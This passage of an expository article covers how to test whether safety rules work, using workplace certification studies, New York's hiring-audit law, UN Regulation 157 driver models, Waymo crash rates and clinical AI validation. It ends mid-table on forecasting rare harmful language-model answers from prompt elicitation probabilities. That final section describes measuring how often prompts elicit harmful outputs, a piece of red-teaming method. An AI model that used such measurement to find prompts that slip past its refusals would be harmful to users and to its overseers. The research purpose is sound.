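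To separate that head start from the effect of the standard, the researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated how likely each workplace was to seek a certificate, given its characteristics, and paired certified workplaces with uncertified ones that were about equally likely to do so. Using difference-in-differences, they then estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

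According to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, an association of certifiers supplied the certification records. Certifiers have an obvious interest in such a result, but they did not supply the injury data, so it is harder to see how that interest could have shaped the finding.

A Danish study also found that certified workplaces had a lower rate of severe accidents before certification, but it found no improvement afterwards. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched ones between 2010 and 2018. Two years before certification, the rate at the certified workplaces was already 0.86 times the rate at the matched ones. Three years after certification, it was 0.85 times (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.97). A further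 cut of 20% would have lowered the ratio to about 0.69, below that interval.

The two studies may be less contradictory than they look, partly because they counted different kinds of injury. Firms also have to prepare for an audit before they can be certified, and Dyreborg and colleagues point out that the Danish workplaces may have become safer during that preparation. If so, the standard deserves some credit for that earlier improvement. To find out, a researcher would need accident records from before the preparation began.

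In Spain, the selection seems to run in the opposite direction. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, used a survey of 5,147 firms and found that certification was more common in industries with more accidents. Firms in dangerous industries face more scrutiny, and a certificate is one way to show commitment to safety. Certified firms reported 13% fewer minor accidents per employee and 37% fewer serious ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. They also reported far more deaths per employee, a statistically significant difference, but this doesn't show that the standard causes deaths, because certified firms were more often in dangerous industries.

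Studies that compare failures at companies with and without ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are hard to find. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, links a list of AI threats to the standard's controls and sorts 133 incidents into the list's nine categories. Every incident fitted a category, which shows that the categories are broad enough to cover these incidents. Huwyler did not compare certified companies with others, so this result is not evidence about the standard's effect.

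For now, the workplace studies are the best guide to what such a comparison might find, and they suggest a reduction of between zero and about 20%. A tester would need about 640 incidents in total, across two groups of equal exposure, for an 80% chance of detecting even a 20% reduction. The AI Incident Database recorded 595 incidents in 2024 and 2025 together, and many of those records do not identify a firm. A first study of ISO/IEC 42001 would do better to count something more frequent, such as errors that customers report or planted faults that staff fail to notice.

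Workplace evidence also suggests that other kinds of rule may achieve more. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* concludes that engineering controls, such as guards on machines, reduce injuries more than other approaches. Legislation also helps, but has smaller effects. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to an engineering control might be a technical barrier that stops it making payments, rather than a policy on how staff should supervise its payments. Whether the same ranking holds for AI is untested.

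### When nobody can see who complied

Researchers can find out which workplaces hold an OHSAS 18001 certificate, but not which employers comply with Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates.

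The audit reports impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of the applicants in one group and 50% in the most successful group, the first group's ratio is 0.6. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low.

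For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Finding no audit report for about 95% of the employers does not show that they were all breaking the law.

The law applies only if an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one be covered, depending on how much weight each gives the score, which outsiders cannot see. If an employer has no audit on its website, it might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers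 that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed.

The published audits also don't represent the tools on the market well. Of the 386 impact ratios they report, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold an audit, because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, while a discrimination case can cost much more.

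Suppose that 50 of 100 audits contain a ratio below 0.8 and the other 50 are clean. If employers post 30 of the clean audits and three of the others, 91% of the posted audits will be clean. A tester who saw only the posted audits would think the city's employers used fairer software than they do. This is selection on the outcome again, except that here most of the failures are missing.

Reviewers disagreed even about the posted documents. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 posted bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. Complaints were no better an indicator of non-compliance,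 because 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

Errors on that scale can hide a real effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 employers, 500 comply with a rule and 2% of them fail, while the other 500 do not comply and 6% of them fail. If an assessor mislabels 30% of each group, the employers labelled compliant will have 16 failures and those labelled non-compliant will have 24. The tester would then measure a one-third reduction in failures, although the rule actually cuts them by two-thirds.

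That calculation assumes the assessor makes the same mistakes about employers that failed as about those that did not. An assessor who knows which ones failed may search their files more thoroughly and find more violations, which would make even a useless rule look protective. Assessors should therefore finish judging compliance before they see the outcomes.

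## Calibrating numerical rules against measured behaviour

Judging who complied with a rule is much easier when the rule is a formula, because a computer can apply it to recorded events. UN Regulation 157, the approval rule for cars that steer and brake for themselves on motorways, contains several such formulas. Researchers have compared them with what human drivers did when another car moved into their lane.

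### Which collisions a car must avoid

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) prohibits automated cars from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For cut-ins, a common danger in which a slower car moves into the lane just ahead, the regulation uses an equation to determine which collisions are preventable.

The equation uses the time to collision, which is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If the gap is 20 m and closes at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 2 seconds. The automated car must avoid the collision whenever

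time to collision > closing speed / 12 + 0.35 s

with the speed in metres per second. The measurement applies at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The other car must also hold a steady speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

The 12 comes from hard braking at 6 m/s². A car closing at speed *v* and braking at that rate needs *v*²/12 metres to stop closing, which it would cover in *v*/12 seconds at its original closing speed. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for perceiving the danger and building up the braking, as Mattas, Albano and colleagues explain in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). At a closing speed of 10 m/s the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. At 20 m/s it is 2.02 seconds, or about 40 m.

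No human reacts in 0.35 seconds, so this is a limit for machines. In situations the equation doesn't cover, such as a car that cuts in and then brakes, the automated car must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". An annex describes two reference driver models that manufacturers and authorities may use as guidance. The event is simulated with one of the models controlling the car. If the simulated car avoids the collision, the event counts as preventable, and the automated car should avoid it too.

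### Two versions of a careful driver

The competent-and-careful model represents a driver who reacts to emergencies. Cars normally wander a little within their lanes, so the simulated driver ignores a neighbouring car until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Braking reaches its full strength of about 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 seconds.

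These delays stay the same however fast the other car moves sideways. Suppose that car is 1.8 m wide and starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane. If it drifts across at 0.5 m/s, it is 0.1 m over the lane marking when the model can first brake, compared with 1.25 m over at 1.5 m/s.

The Fuzzy Safety Model, which Mattas and colleagues designed, represents a driver who anticipates. It checks whether the other car, at its present sideways speed, would reach the automated car's path before the automated car had passed. If so, the model works out how hard to brake from two scores between 0 and 1. ("Fuzzy" means that danger is a matter of degree, with no sharp line between safe and unsafe.)

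A proactive score measures whether the automated car could still stop if the other car suddenly braked hard. It is 0 if comfortable braking at 4 m/s² would be enough and rises to 1 as the braking needed approaches the car's maximum of 6 m/s². The model multiplies this score by 4 m/s² to set the car's braking. A critical score rises above 0 only when the automated car can no longer slow comfortably to the other car's present speed, and it raises the braking from 4 towards 6 m/s².

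To compare the rules, consider an automated car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when another car, travelling at 20 m/s, begins to move into its lane. The gaps below are calculated from the regulation's numbers and assume that neither car has changed speed. They include the equation's 0.35 seconds and the Fuzzy Safety Model's reaction time of 0.75 seconds between the decision to brake and the start of braking.

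| Gap | Time to collision | What happens at this gap |
|---|---|---|
| 110 m | 11 s | The Fuzzy Safety Model decides to brake very gently |
| 71 m | 7.1 s | The Fuzzy Safety Model decides to brake at 4 m/s² |
| 20 m | 2 s | The competent-and-careful model may start to brake, and the Fuzzy Safety Model decides to brake harder than 4 m/s² |
| 16 m | 1.6 s | The Fuzzy Safety Model decides to brake at 6 m/s² |
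| 11.8 m | 1.18 s | The equation's limit: with any larger gap, the car must avoid a collision |

The Fuzzy Safety Model is also very sensitive to sideways movement. If both cars are 4.5 m long, the gap is 90 m and the cars are 1.6 m apart sideways, a drift of just over 0.16 m/s makes the model brake.

### Evidence from ordinary motorway traffic

Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the rules on highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They picked the 99 most severe cut-ins, in which the time to collision fell to 5 seconds or less. None of the drivers crashed, so the correct classification for all 99 was "preventable".

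The researchers also found 243,897 pairs of vehicles that travelled in adjacent lanes and stayed in them. Neither vehicle needed to brake for the other in these cases. The researchers tested the regulation's rules, their own model and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a framework from the company Mobileye.

| Rule | Cut-ins wrongly judged unpreventable, of 99 | Pairs with needless braking, of 243,897 |
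|---|---|---|
| The regulation's equation | 14 | 0 |
| Competent-and-careful model | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins that the equation and the competent-and-careful model got wrong, the human drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². Mattas and colleagues attribute this to anticipation and show examples of drivers easing off seconds before the other car reached the lane marking. A model that reacts only to emergencies can't reproduce this anticipation. Mattas and colleagues proposed their own model for an amendment to the regulation, and it is now one of the two models in the annex.

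The 15,782 cases of needless braking amount to a false alarm rate of 6.5%. Most of that braking was gentle, while RSS braked less often but much harder. The real drivers also slowed at some point in 190,063 of the pairs, though usually nobody can tell whether the neighbouring car was the reason.

A perfect score on the 99 cut-ins is weak evidence that a model is accurate, because a model that classified every event as preventable would also score perfectly. The adjacent-lane test can identify a model that brakes too readily, but not one that classifies unavoidable collisions as preventable. Only crashes that competent drivers failed to avoid could reveal that error, and highD contains no crashes. Mattas and colleagues did not calibrate any of the models because, as they acknowledge, their sample was small.

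They also tested slightly different rules from the ones now in force. Their Fuzzy Safety Model treated 3 m/s² as comfortable braking, while the regulation uses 4 m/s². In the example above, their version would trigger braking at 148 m rather than the regulation's 110 m, so the regulation's version probably triggers unnecessary braking less often.

Their competent-and-careful model also differed from the regulation, which allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk. They replaced that time with a fixed distance, 0.72 m of sideways movement by the other car. The two are equivalent only if the car moves sideways at 1.8 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, it would take 1.44 seconds to cover that distance, so some of the nine errors may come from how they coded the rule. Even when a rule is a formula, a tester has to check that everyone is running the same version.

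### Thirty-eight near-crashes

The regulation uses the models to judge dangerous events, but highD consists mostly of uneventful driving. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models on near-crashes instead. Its data came from SHRP2, an American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers, some for as long as three years.

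For each of 38 cut-ins, the researchers reconstructed the paths of both cars from video. They then removed the human driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed, and used one of the models to determine when it would brake. The other car followed its original path. This counterfactual simulation estimates what would have happened with a different driver.

| | Human drivers | Competent-and-careful model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
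|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Braked earlier than the human | – | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the human | – | 27 | 10 |
| Median difference from the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The competent-and-careful model crashed when the other car moved sideways relatively fast, as its fixed delays would suggest. In four events it never braked, mostly because the other car sped up and the time to collision stayed above 2 seconds. None of these four events ended in a crash. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked more than 2 seconds before the human in five events. In one event, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

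The differences in timing are too large and consistent to be chance, but the crash counts are much weaker evidence. In 14 of the 38 events, the cars would have missed each other even if nobody had braked, so only 24 tested a model's ability to avoid a crash. A model that crashed in 5% of such events would still have a 29% chance of avoiding a crash in all 24. The Fuzzy Safety Model had no crashes in these events, but it could still have a fairly poor record in the long run.

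The human drivers had no crashes because the study selected near-crashes, which are by definition events where the driver avoided the crash. The study therefore can't show that people are safer than the competent-and-careful model overall. It does show that the model fails a minimum requirement Olleja and colleagues set for any such benchmark, which is to avoid the crashes that a competent and careful driver avoids.

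The 38 drivers were not necessarily competent and careful. An earlier project had taken the first 209 suitable events from a list of 685 and reduced them to 51, leaving out drivers who steered away instead of braking and those whose distraction had contributed to the event. Olleja and colleagues then dropped 13 of those 51, mostly because of poor video.

Of the remaining drivers, 66% were under 35, compared with 32% of licensed drivers in the United States. Younger drivers tend to notice hazards later. If more experienced drivers would have braked sooner, the competent-and-careful model matches a competent and careful driver even less well than the results suggest, and the Fuzzy Safety Model matches one better. Leaving out distracted drivers pushes the results the other way, as does SHRP2's method of finding near-crashes, which relied on signs such as hard braking and could miss drivers who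 never reacted.

That method also matters for the charge that the Fuzzy Safety Model is too cautious. A driver who sees a cut-in coming and eases off early may never have to brake hard, so the event may never enter the list. The sample therefore probably lacks many of the drivers the model is supposed to represent. Braking 0.7 seconds earlier than people who ended up in a near-crash may be what a careful driver does. The model's braking for cars that never left their lane is stronger evidence that it is oversensitive.

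### What each error does to an approval

A reference model that brakes too late makes the rule too lenient. The model crashes in events where a careful driver would avoid a crash, so those events count as unpreventable, and an authority could approve an automated car that crashes in them too.

A model that brakes too early can make the rule too strict. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly within its lane and swerves out of it a second or two later. The Fuzzy Safety Model slows at the drift, so it has enough room to avoid a collision when the car swerves. A careful person would probably ignore the drift and might then be unable to avoid the collision. Because the model avoids it, the collision counts as preventable, and an automated car that performs only as well as the careful person fails.

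Some people may see no harm in a strict model, since a machine can watch every direction at once. The regulation also requires automated cars to show "anticipatory behaviour", which the competent-and-careful model lacks. Mattas and colleagues add that a strict model need not lead to jerky driving, because manufacturers can choose how their cars avoid a collision, for instance by reacting faster.

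But as Olleja (2026) points out in the doctoral thesis *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, too strict a benchmark could also keep a system off the road that would have reduced crashes. A regulator may reasonably demand more than human performance, but it should then make that demand explicit, as the 0.35 seconds in the equation does. Calling the benchmark a competent and careful human makes it a claim about people that measurements can disprove.

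The legal force of the models is also unclear. Olleja notes that nobody has established what "guidance" means here, and fears that developers will treat outperforming the models as proof that their systems are good enough. The annex does not rank the two models, so a manufacturer whose car crashes in a test could cite the competent-and-careful model to argue that the crash was unpreventable, even if the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided a crash in the same test.

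These questions apply widely, since the regulation has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. At least one later amendment dealt with a different subject. It clarified how cars log an aborted lane change, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Olleja's thesis still treats both driver models as part of the regulation in 2026 and describes them as the only ones cited in any regulation, at least in Europe.

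### How simplifying an event changes the verdict

Every rule of this kind leaves something out. The equation assumes that the car cutting in keeps a constant speed, which real drivers often don't do. If the gap is 13 m and closes at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 1.3 seconds, which is above the limit of 1.18 seconds, so the collision counts as preventable under the rule.

If the other car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², as it enters the lane, the automated car crashes. With the same delay of 0.35 seconds and the same braking of 6 m/s², it would need a gap of almost 18 m to stay safe. If the other car accelerates at 2 m/s² instead, 9 m is enough. A gap of 10 m would then be safe, although the equation classifies a crash at that distance as unpreventable.

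| Other car after cutting in | Gap needed | Verdict for a 13 m gap | Verdict for a 10 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 11.8 m | Preventable | Unpreventable |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | 17.9 m | Unpreventable | Unpreventable |
| Accelerates at 2 m/s² | 8.8 m | Preventable | Preventable |

The results also depend on where a simulation starts. The regulation's example cut-ins specify how fast the other car is moving sideways when it is 1.6 m away. Mattas and colleagues extended these examples backwards in time, so that the other car started with no sideways movement and gradually picked up sideways speed. Without this earlier period, a model that anticipates cut-ins would have no chance to respond early, and the test would understate what it can prevent.

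A tester can measure the effect of such choices by running each recorded event twice, once with the cars' real paths and once in simplified form, and counting how often the verdict changes. If it changes often, the simplified test predicts performance on the road poorly, even if the driver model is good.

The word "foreseeable" also needs a number, which the regulation does not give. A natural choice is a frequency. Suppose a country's automated cars meet 50 million cut-ins a year, and an authority decides that a cut-in is foreseeable if those cars would meet one like it at least once a year. The rule then covers cut-ins as rare as one in 50 million.

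No recording of traffic is large enough to show such events directly. If a particular kind of cut-in never appears among 100,000 recorded ones, its true frequency could still be as high as 3.7 in 100,000, or about 1,800 a year. Researchers have to fit a curve to the tightest cut-ins in the data and extend it to tighter, unrecorded ones. Two reasonable curves can give very different frequencies for these, so the authority should specify the method as well as the frequency.

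### Recalibrating the rule

The choice of data matters when adjusting a driver model to match measured behaviour, as an earlier study summarised by Olleja shows. The researchers took events from highD, a dataset of ordinary traffic, and near-crashes from SHRP2, simulated a driver who never reacted, and compared the resulting crashes with real ones from a German database. The simulated crashes were less severe, and an automatic emergency braking system avoided a much larger share of the crashes made from highD than of the real ones. A rule fitted only to ordinary traffic could therefore look better than it is.

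The tester also has to decide whose behaviour to copy. The regulation gives no source for the numbers in the competent-and-careful model. Mattas and colleagues say they came from extensive observation, but Olleja thinks they came from a small group of drivers in a Japanese simulator. The tester could instead ask volunteers to drive carefully and record what they do, or record ordinary drivers and copy someone near the careful end, such as a driver more careful than 80% of the others.

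A rule that combines several percentiles can be much stricter than it looks. If a model has to be more careful than 80% of drivers on each of three unrelated measures, only 0.8% of drivers (0.2³) would meet the standard.

The next choice is the loss, a formula that gives each kind of error a weight. Both tests by Mattas and colleagues used the same recordings, so their errors can be combined in an example. If one wrongly excused cut-in counts as much as 50 cases of needless braking, the competent-and-careful model has a lower total loss (9 × 50 + 3 = 453) than RSS (786). If it counts as much as 100 cases, the competent-and-careful model's total rises to 903 and RSS, still at 786, has the lower loss. The Fuzzy Safety Model, at 15,782, does worse than RSS whatever the weight. But this loss treats a touch on the brakes as equal to an emergency stop, and one that took account of how hard each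 model braked could reverse the order.

For braking times, the loss can set how careful the model is. Suppose the penalty for each second that the model brakes later than a human is four times the penalty for each second that it brakes earlier. The single braking time with the lowest loss is then earlier than 80% of the drivers' times. A regulator who wants a driver more careful than 80% of others can therefore set the penalty ratio at four to one. Equal penalties give the median driver.

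The tester then chooses which parts of the model to adjust. Changing the numbers will not help much if the formula has the wrong shape. Imagine that careful drivers brake 1.2 seconds after a slow cut-in begins and 0.6 seconds after a fast one. A fixed delay of 0.9 seconds is the best compromise, but it is still 0.3 seconds late for the fast cut-ins, which are the dangerous ones. If the slow car moves sideways at 0.5 m/s and the fast one at 1.5 m/s, a formula with two adjustable numbers fits both:

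delay = 1.5 − 0.6 × sideways speed

Olleja and colleagues recommend adding urgency to both models, perhaps through the other car's sideways speed. A study of 1,073 lane changes near Gothenburg, included in Olleja's thesis, already defines the start of a lane change by sideways speed and position together. Waymo, which runs automated taxis, has a model in which the driver starts to react when events differ from what a driver would expect. However, the model assumes that the driver is always looking at the danger, which no person can do.

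Adding anticipation will not improve every verdict. Mattas and colleagues simulated cut-outs, in which the car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary obstacle. At 60 km/h, every model they tried could stop in time. At higher motorway speeds, all of them failed in a few cases, and anticipation did not help because the obstacle was hidden. Those results depended on reaction time and maximum braking, so these are the values to calibrate for cut-outs.

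Once the tester has chosen the data, the loss and the adjustable numbers, a computer can search for the values with the lowest total loss. The tester should then freeze the formula and try it on critical events not used in the fitting, preferably from different drivers and another country. The tester should also run the same version on ordinary traffic, to count needless braking, and on real crashes, to check whether it wrongly classifies unavoidable crashes as ones a careful driver could have avoided. Finding out whether cars approved under the new numbers crash less per mile requires fleet records.

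To be reasonably sure that a model crashes in fewer than 5% of the events that careful drivers survive, a tester would need to run it through 59 such events without a crash. Of the 209 near-crashes reviewed in the earlier project, 24 could test crash avoidance. At that rate, a tester would have to review about 510 near-crashes to find 59, and the original list had 685.

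## Checking predicted failure rates against observed ones

A car can outperform both reference driver models in simulation and still crash too often on real roads. A tester can find this out only by counting crashes in use and comparing the count with a prediction. The same comparison can test any claim that a system will fail at rate *r*, whether exposure is measured in miles, patients or conversations.

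### Expected and observed failures

The tester multiplies the claimed rate by the exposure to get an expected number of failures. Suppose a manufacturer says its delivery robots will hit a pedestrian once per million kilometres, and the robots cover 8 million kilometres in a year. The expected number of collisions is eight. If 15 happen, the observed-to-expected ratio is 15/8, or 1.88.

Some of the excess could be bad luck. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when events occur independently at a steady average rate. If the true average were eight a year, 15 or more collisions would occur in 1.7% of years. A 95% interval runs from the lowest to the highest average compatible with the count. An average of 8.4 would produce 15 or more collisions 2.5% of the time, and an average of 24.7 would produce 15 or fewer 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by eight gives an interval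 of about 1.05 to 3.09 for the ratio of the true rate to the promised one. The manufacturer's claim is probably wrong, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% above the promised rate to about three times that rate.

Paiva and Tewari (2022), in *Methodology for Testing and Evaluation of Safety Analytics Approaches*, model workplace incidents with the same distribution and note that it assumes one event does not change the chance of another. A fleet of robots can easily violate that assumption because every robot runs the same code. If the 15 collisions came from five software faults that each caused three, the tester has only five independent events. The interval then widens to between 0.6 and 4.4, so the claim could still be true.

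A system with no recorded failures still has an upper limit on its failure rate. If it fails with probability *r* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 patients without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. (A two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one, and uses 3.7 in place of 3.)

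When a harm is rare, the rule requires a large amount of exposure. Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in 2016, when the commonly cited US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

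Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, with only a 22% chance of having none. A realistic test has to allow for some deaths, so it needs more driving. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a calculation from German accident statistics that it would take 6.62 billion test kilometres to show that a car is about twice as good as human drivers. They add that the distance would grow if the comparison left out careless drivers.

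### Automated cars against human drivers

Waymo's automated taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact* page. That is nearly Kalra and Paddock's figure, but Waymo considers it too little for a statistical comparison of deaths and publishes results for more common outcomes. Waymo compares these results with the human crash rate instead of a predicted rate, which tests the claim that the cars are safer than the drivers around them.

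The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Crash rates vary within a city, so Waymo weights the benchmark toward the areas where its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Observed | Ratio (95% interval) |
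|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, so any serious doubt must be about the benchmark or the definitions. One doubtful number is the human injury rate, which Waymo raises to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not apply this correction to the other two outcomes.

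*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, found a smaller reduction using a broader category of crashes. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Because the federal crash-reporting order covered many minor scrapes, they read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

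Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes between 2021 and 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. The cars covered about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. At the human rate, the cars would have had 203 crashes, so the ratio of actual to expected crashes is 0.32, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.40. Teoh and colleagues concede that their coding is subjective, but they would have had to overlook about 139 reportable crashes to erase the difference.

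The results for single cities are less certain. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35%, but Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses cover different years and outcomes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. According to Collision Repair Mag, the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles there. Drivers with the average human rate would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or fewer would have greatly changed the result.

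Mismatched units can produce a bigger error than any of these. US police data for 2022 contain 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. An automated fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Compared with the first figure, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would appear to crash about 75% more often.

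*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates a rate of 1.67 incidents per million automated miles and compares it with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles nationally. The first rate is mismatched, as the paper acknowledges, because the incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses and software anomalies, while the miles were from California alone.

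Empty cars complicate any comparison of injuries. In Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 52.1% of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside, who could therefore not be hurt. Jang compared the share of crashes that injured someone:

| Crashes | Share with an injury |
|---|---|
| All driverless cars | 28.1% |
| Driverless cars with a passenger | 43.8% |
| Human-driven vehicles | 65.6% |

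Looking only at occupied cars removes about 42% of the gap in how severe crashes are once they happen. This comparison doesn't measure how often crashes happen, so it doesn't show that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage is an illusion. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

Tows are also a poor measure of a crash's severity, because operators collect an automated car that cannot resume driving itself even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as serious, reversing crashes' share of automated crashes was 10.3 times their share of human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

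Some findings agree across methods. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. If human drivers rear-end others as often as they are rear-ended, these figures imply that Waymo's cars rear-end another vehicle 0.15 times for each time they are rear-ended (0.09 / 0.60). Jang's estimate of this ratio, which covers every operator and doesn't require mileage data, is 0.12. But both estimates rely on the same federal crash reports, so an error in the reports could affect both.

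Critics also object to using the average human driver as the benchmark. A Streetsblog USA headline calls the human safety bar "way too low". The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, whereas the standard in UN Regulation 157 is a competent and careful driver. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. The closest available test uses insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but these figures don't show how Waymo compares with careful drivers.

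The results also apply only to Waymo, because other operators published few or no mileage figures. Waymo's totals combine every software version since the service began, so they describe an average of past releases. A regulator deciding whether to allow the next release has to assume it will behave like the earlier ones.

### Stated accuracy and the next hospital

Makers of clinical AI usually report how accurate a product was on their own test patients, and hospitals that buy it treat that figure as a forecast. External validation checks the forecast on patients from places that were not involved in developing the product. Because the FDA's 510(k) route requires no prospective evidence, this check may happen only after hospitals have started using the product.

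The best-known failure is a model that Epic included in its patient-record software to warn hospitals which patients were likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33% and its false alarm rate about 17%. These two rates would be equal if alerts were issued at random, so the model predicted sepsis better than chance, but much less well than Epic had reported.

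With that many cases, chance cannot explain the gap. When stated and observed accuracy differ this much, a tester should check whether both evaluations defined the illness the same way and counted the same alerts. An alert that arrives after a doctor has prescribed antibiotics might count as a success in one evaluation and as useless in another.

A forecast can also fail when the software performs as it did in development. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. In a test set of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are ill, it raises 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so two-thirds of its alerts are right. On a ward where 20 of 1,000 patients are ill, it raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 14% are right. A developer who promised that "two out of three alerts are correct" would have made a false prediction about that ward, although the sensitivity and false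 alarm rate had not changed. The tester should therefore compare each of these figures separately.

### Forecasting rare answers from a small test

Developers usually test language models on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users send billions a day. By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 prompts without a harmful answer only rules out rates above three in 1,000. At a billion prompts a day, a rate of three in 1,000 would mean three million harmful answers daily.

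In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on a single try. This let them learn more from each prompt, because models choose their words partly at random and a prompt that the model refuses once might succeed on the thousandth attempt. They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

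The elicitation probability of the most dangerous prompt among *n* grows regularly enough to extrapolate to larger *n*. Its negative logarithm tends to shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In the invented figures below, the measured values are 9.2 for 100 prompts and 6.9 for 1,000, so the factor is 0.75.

| Prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
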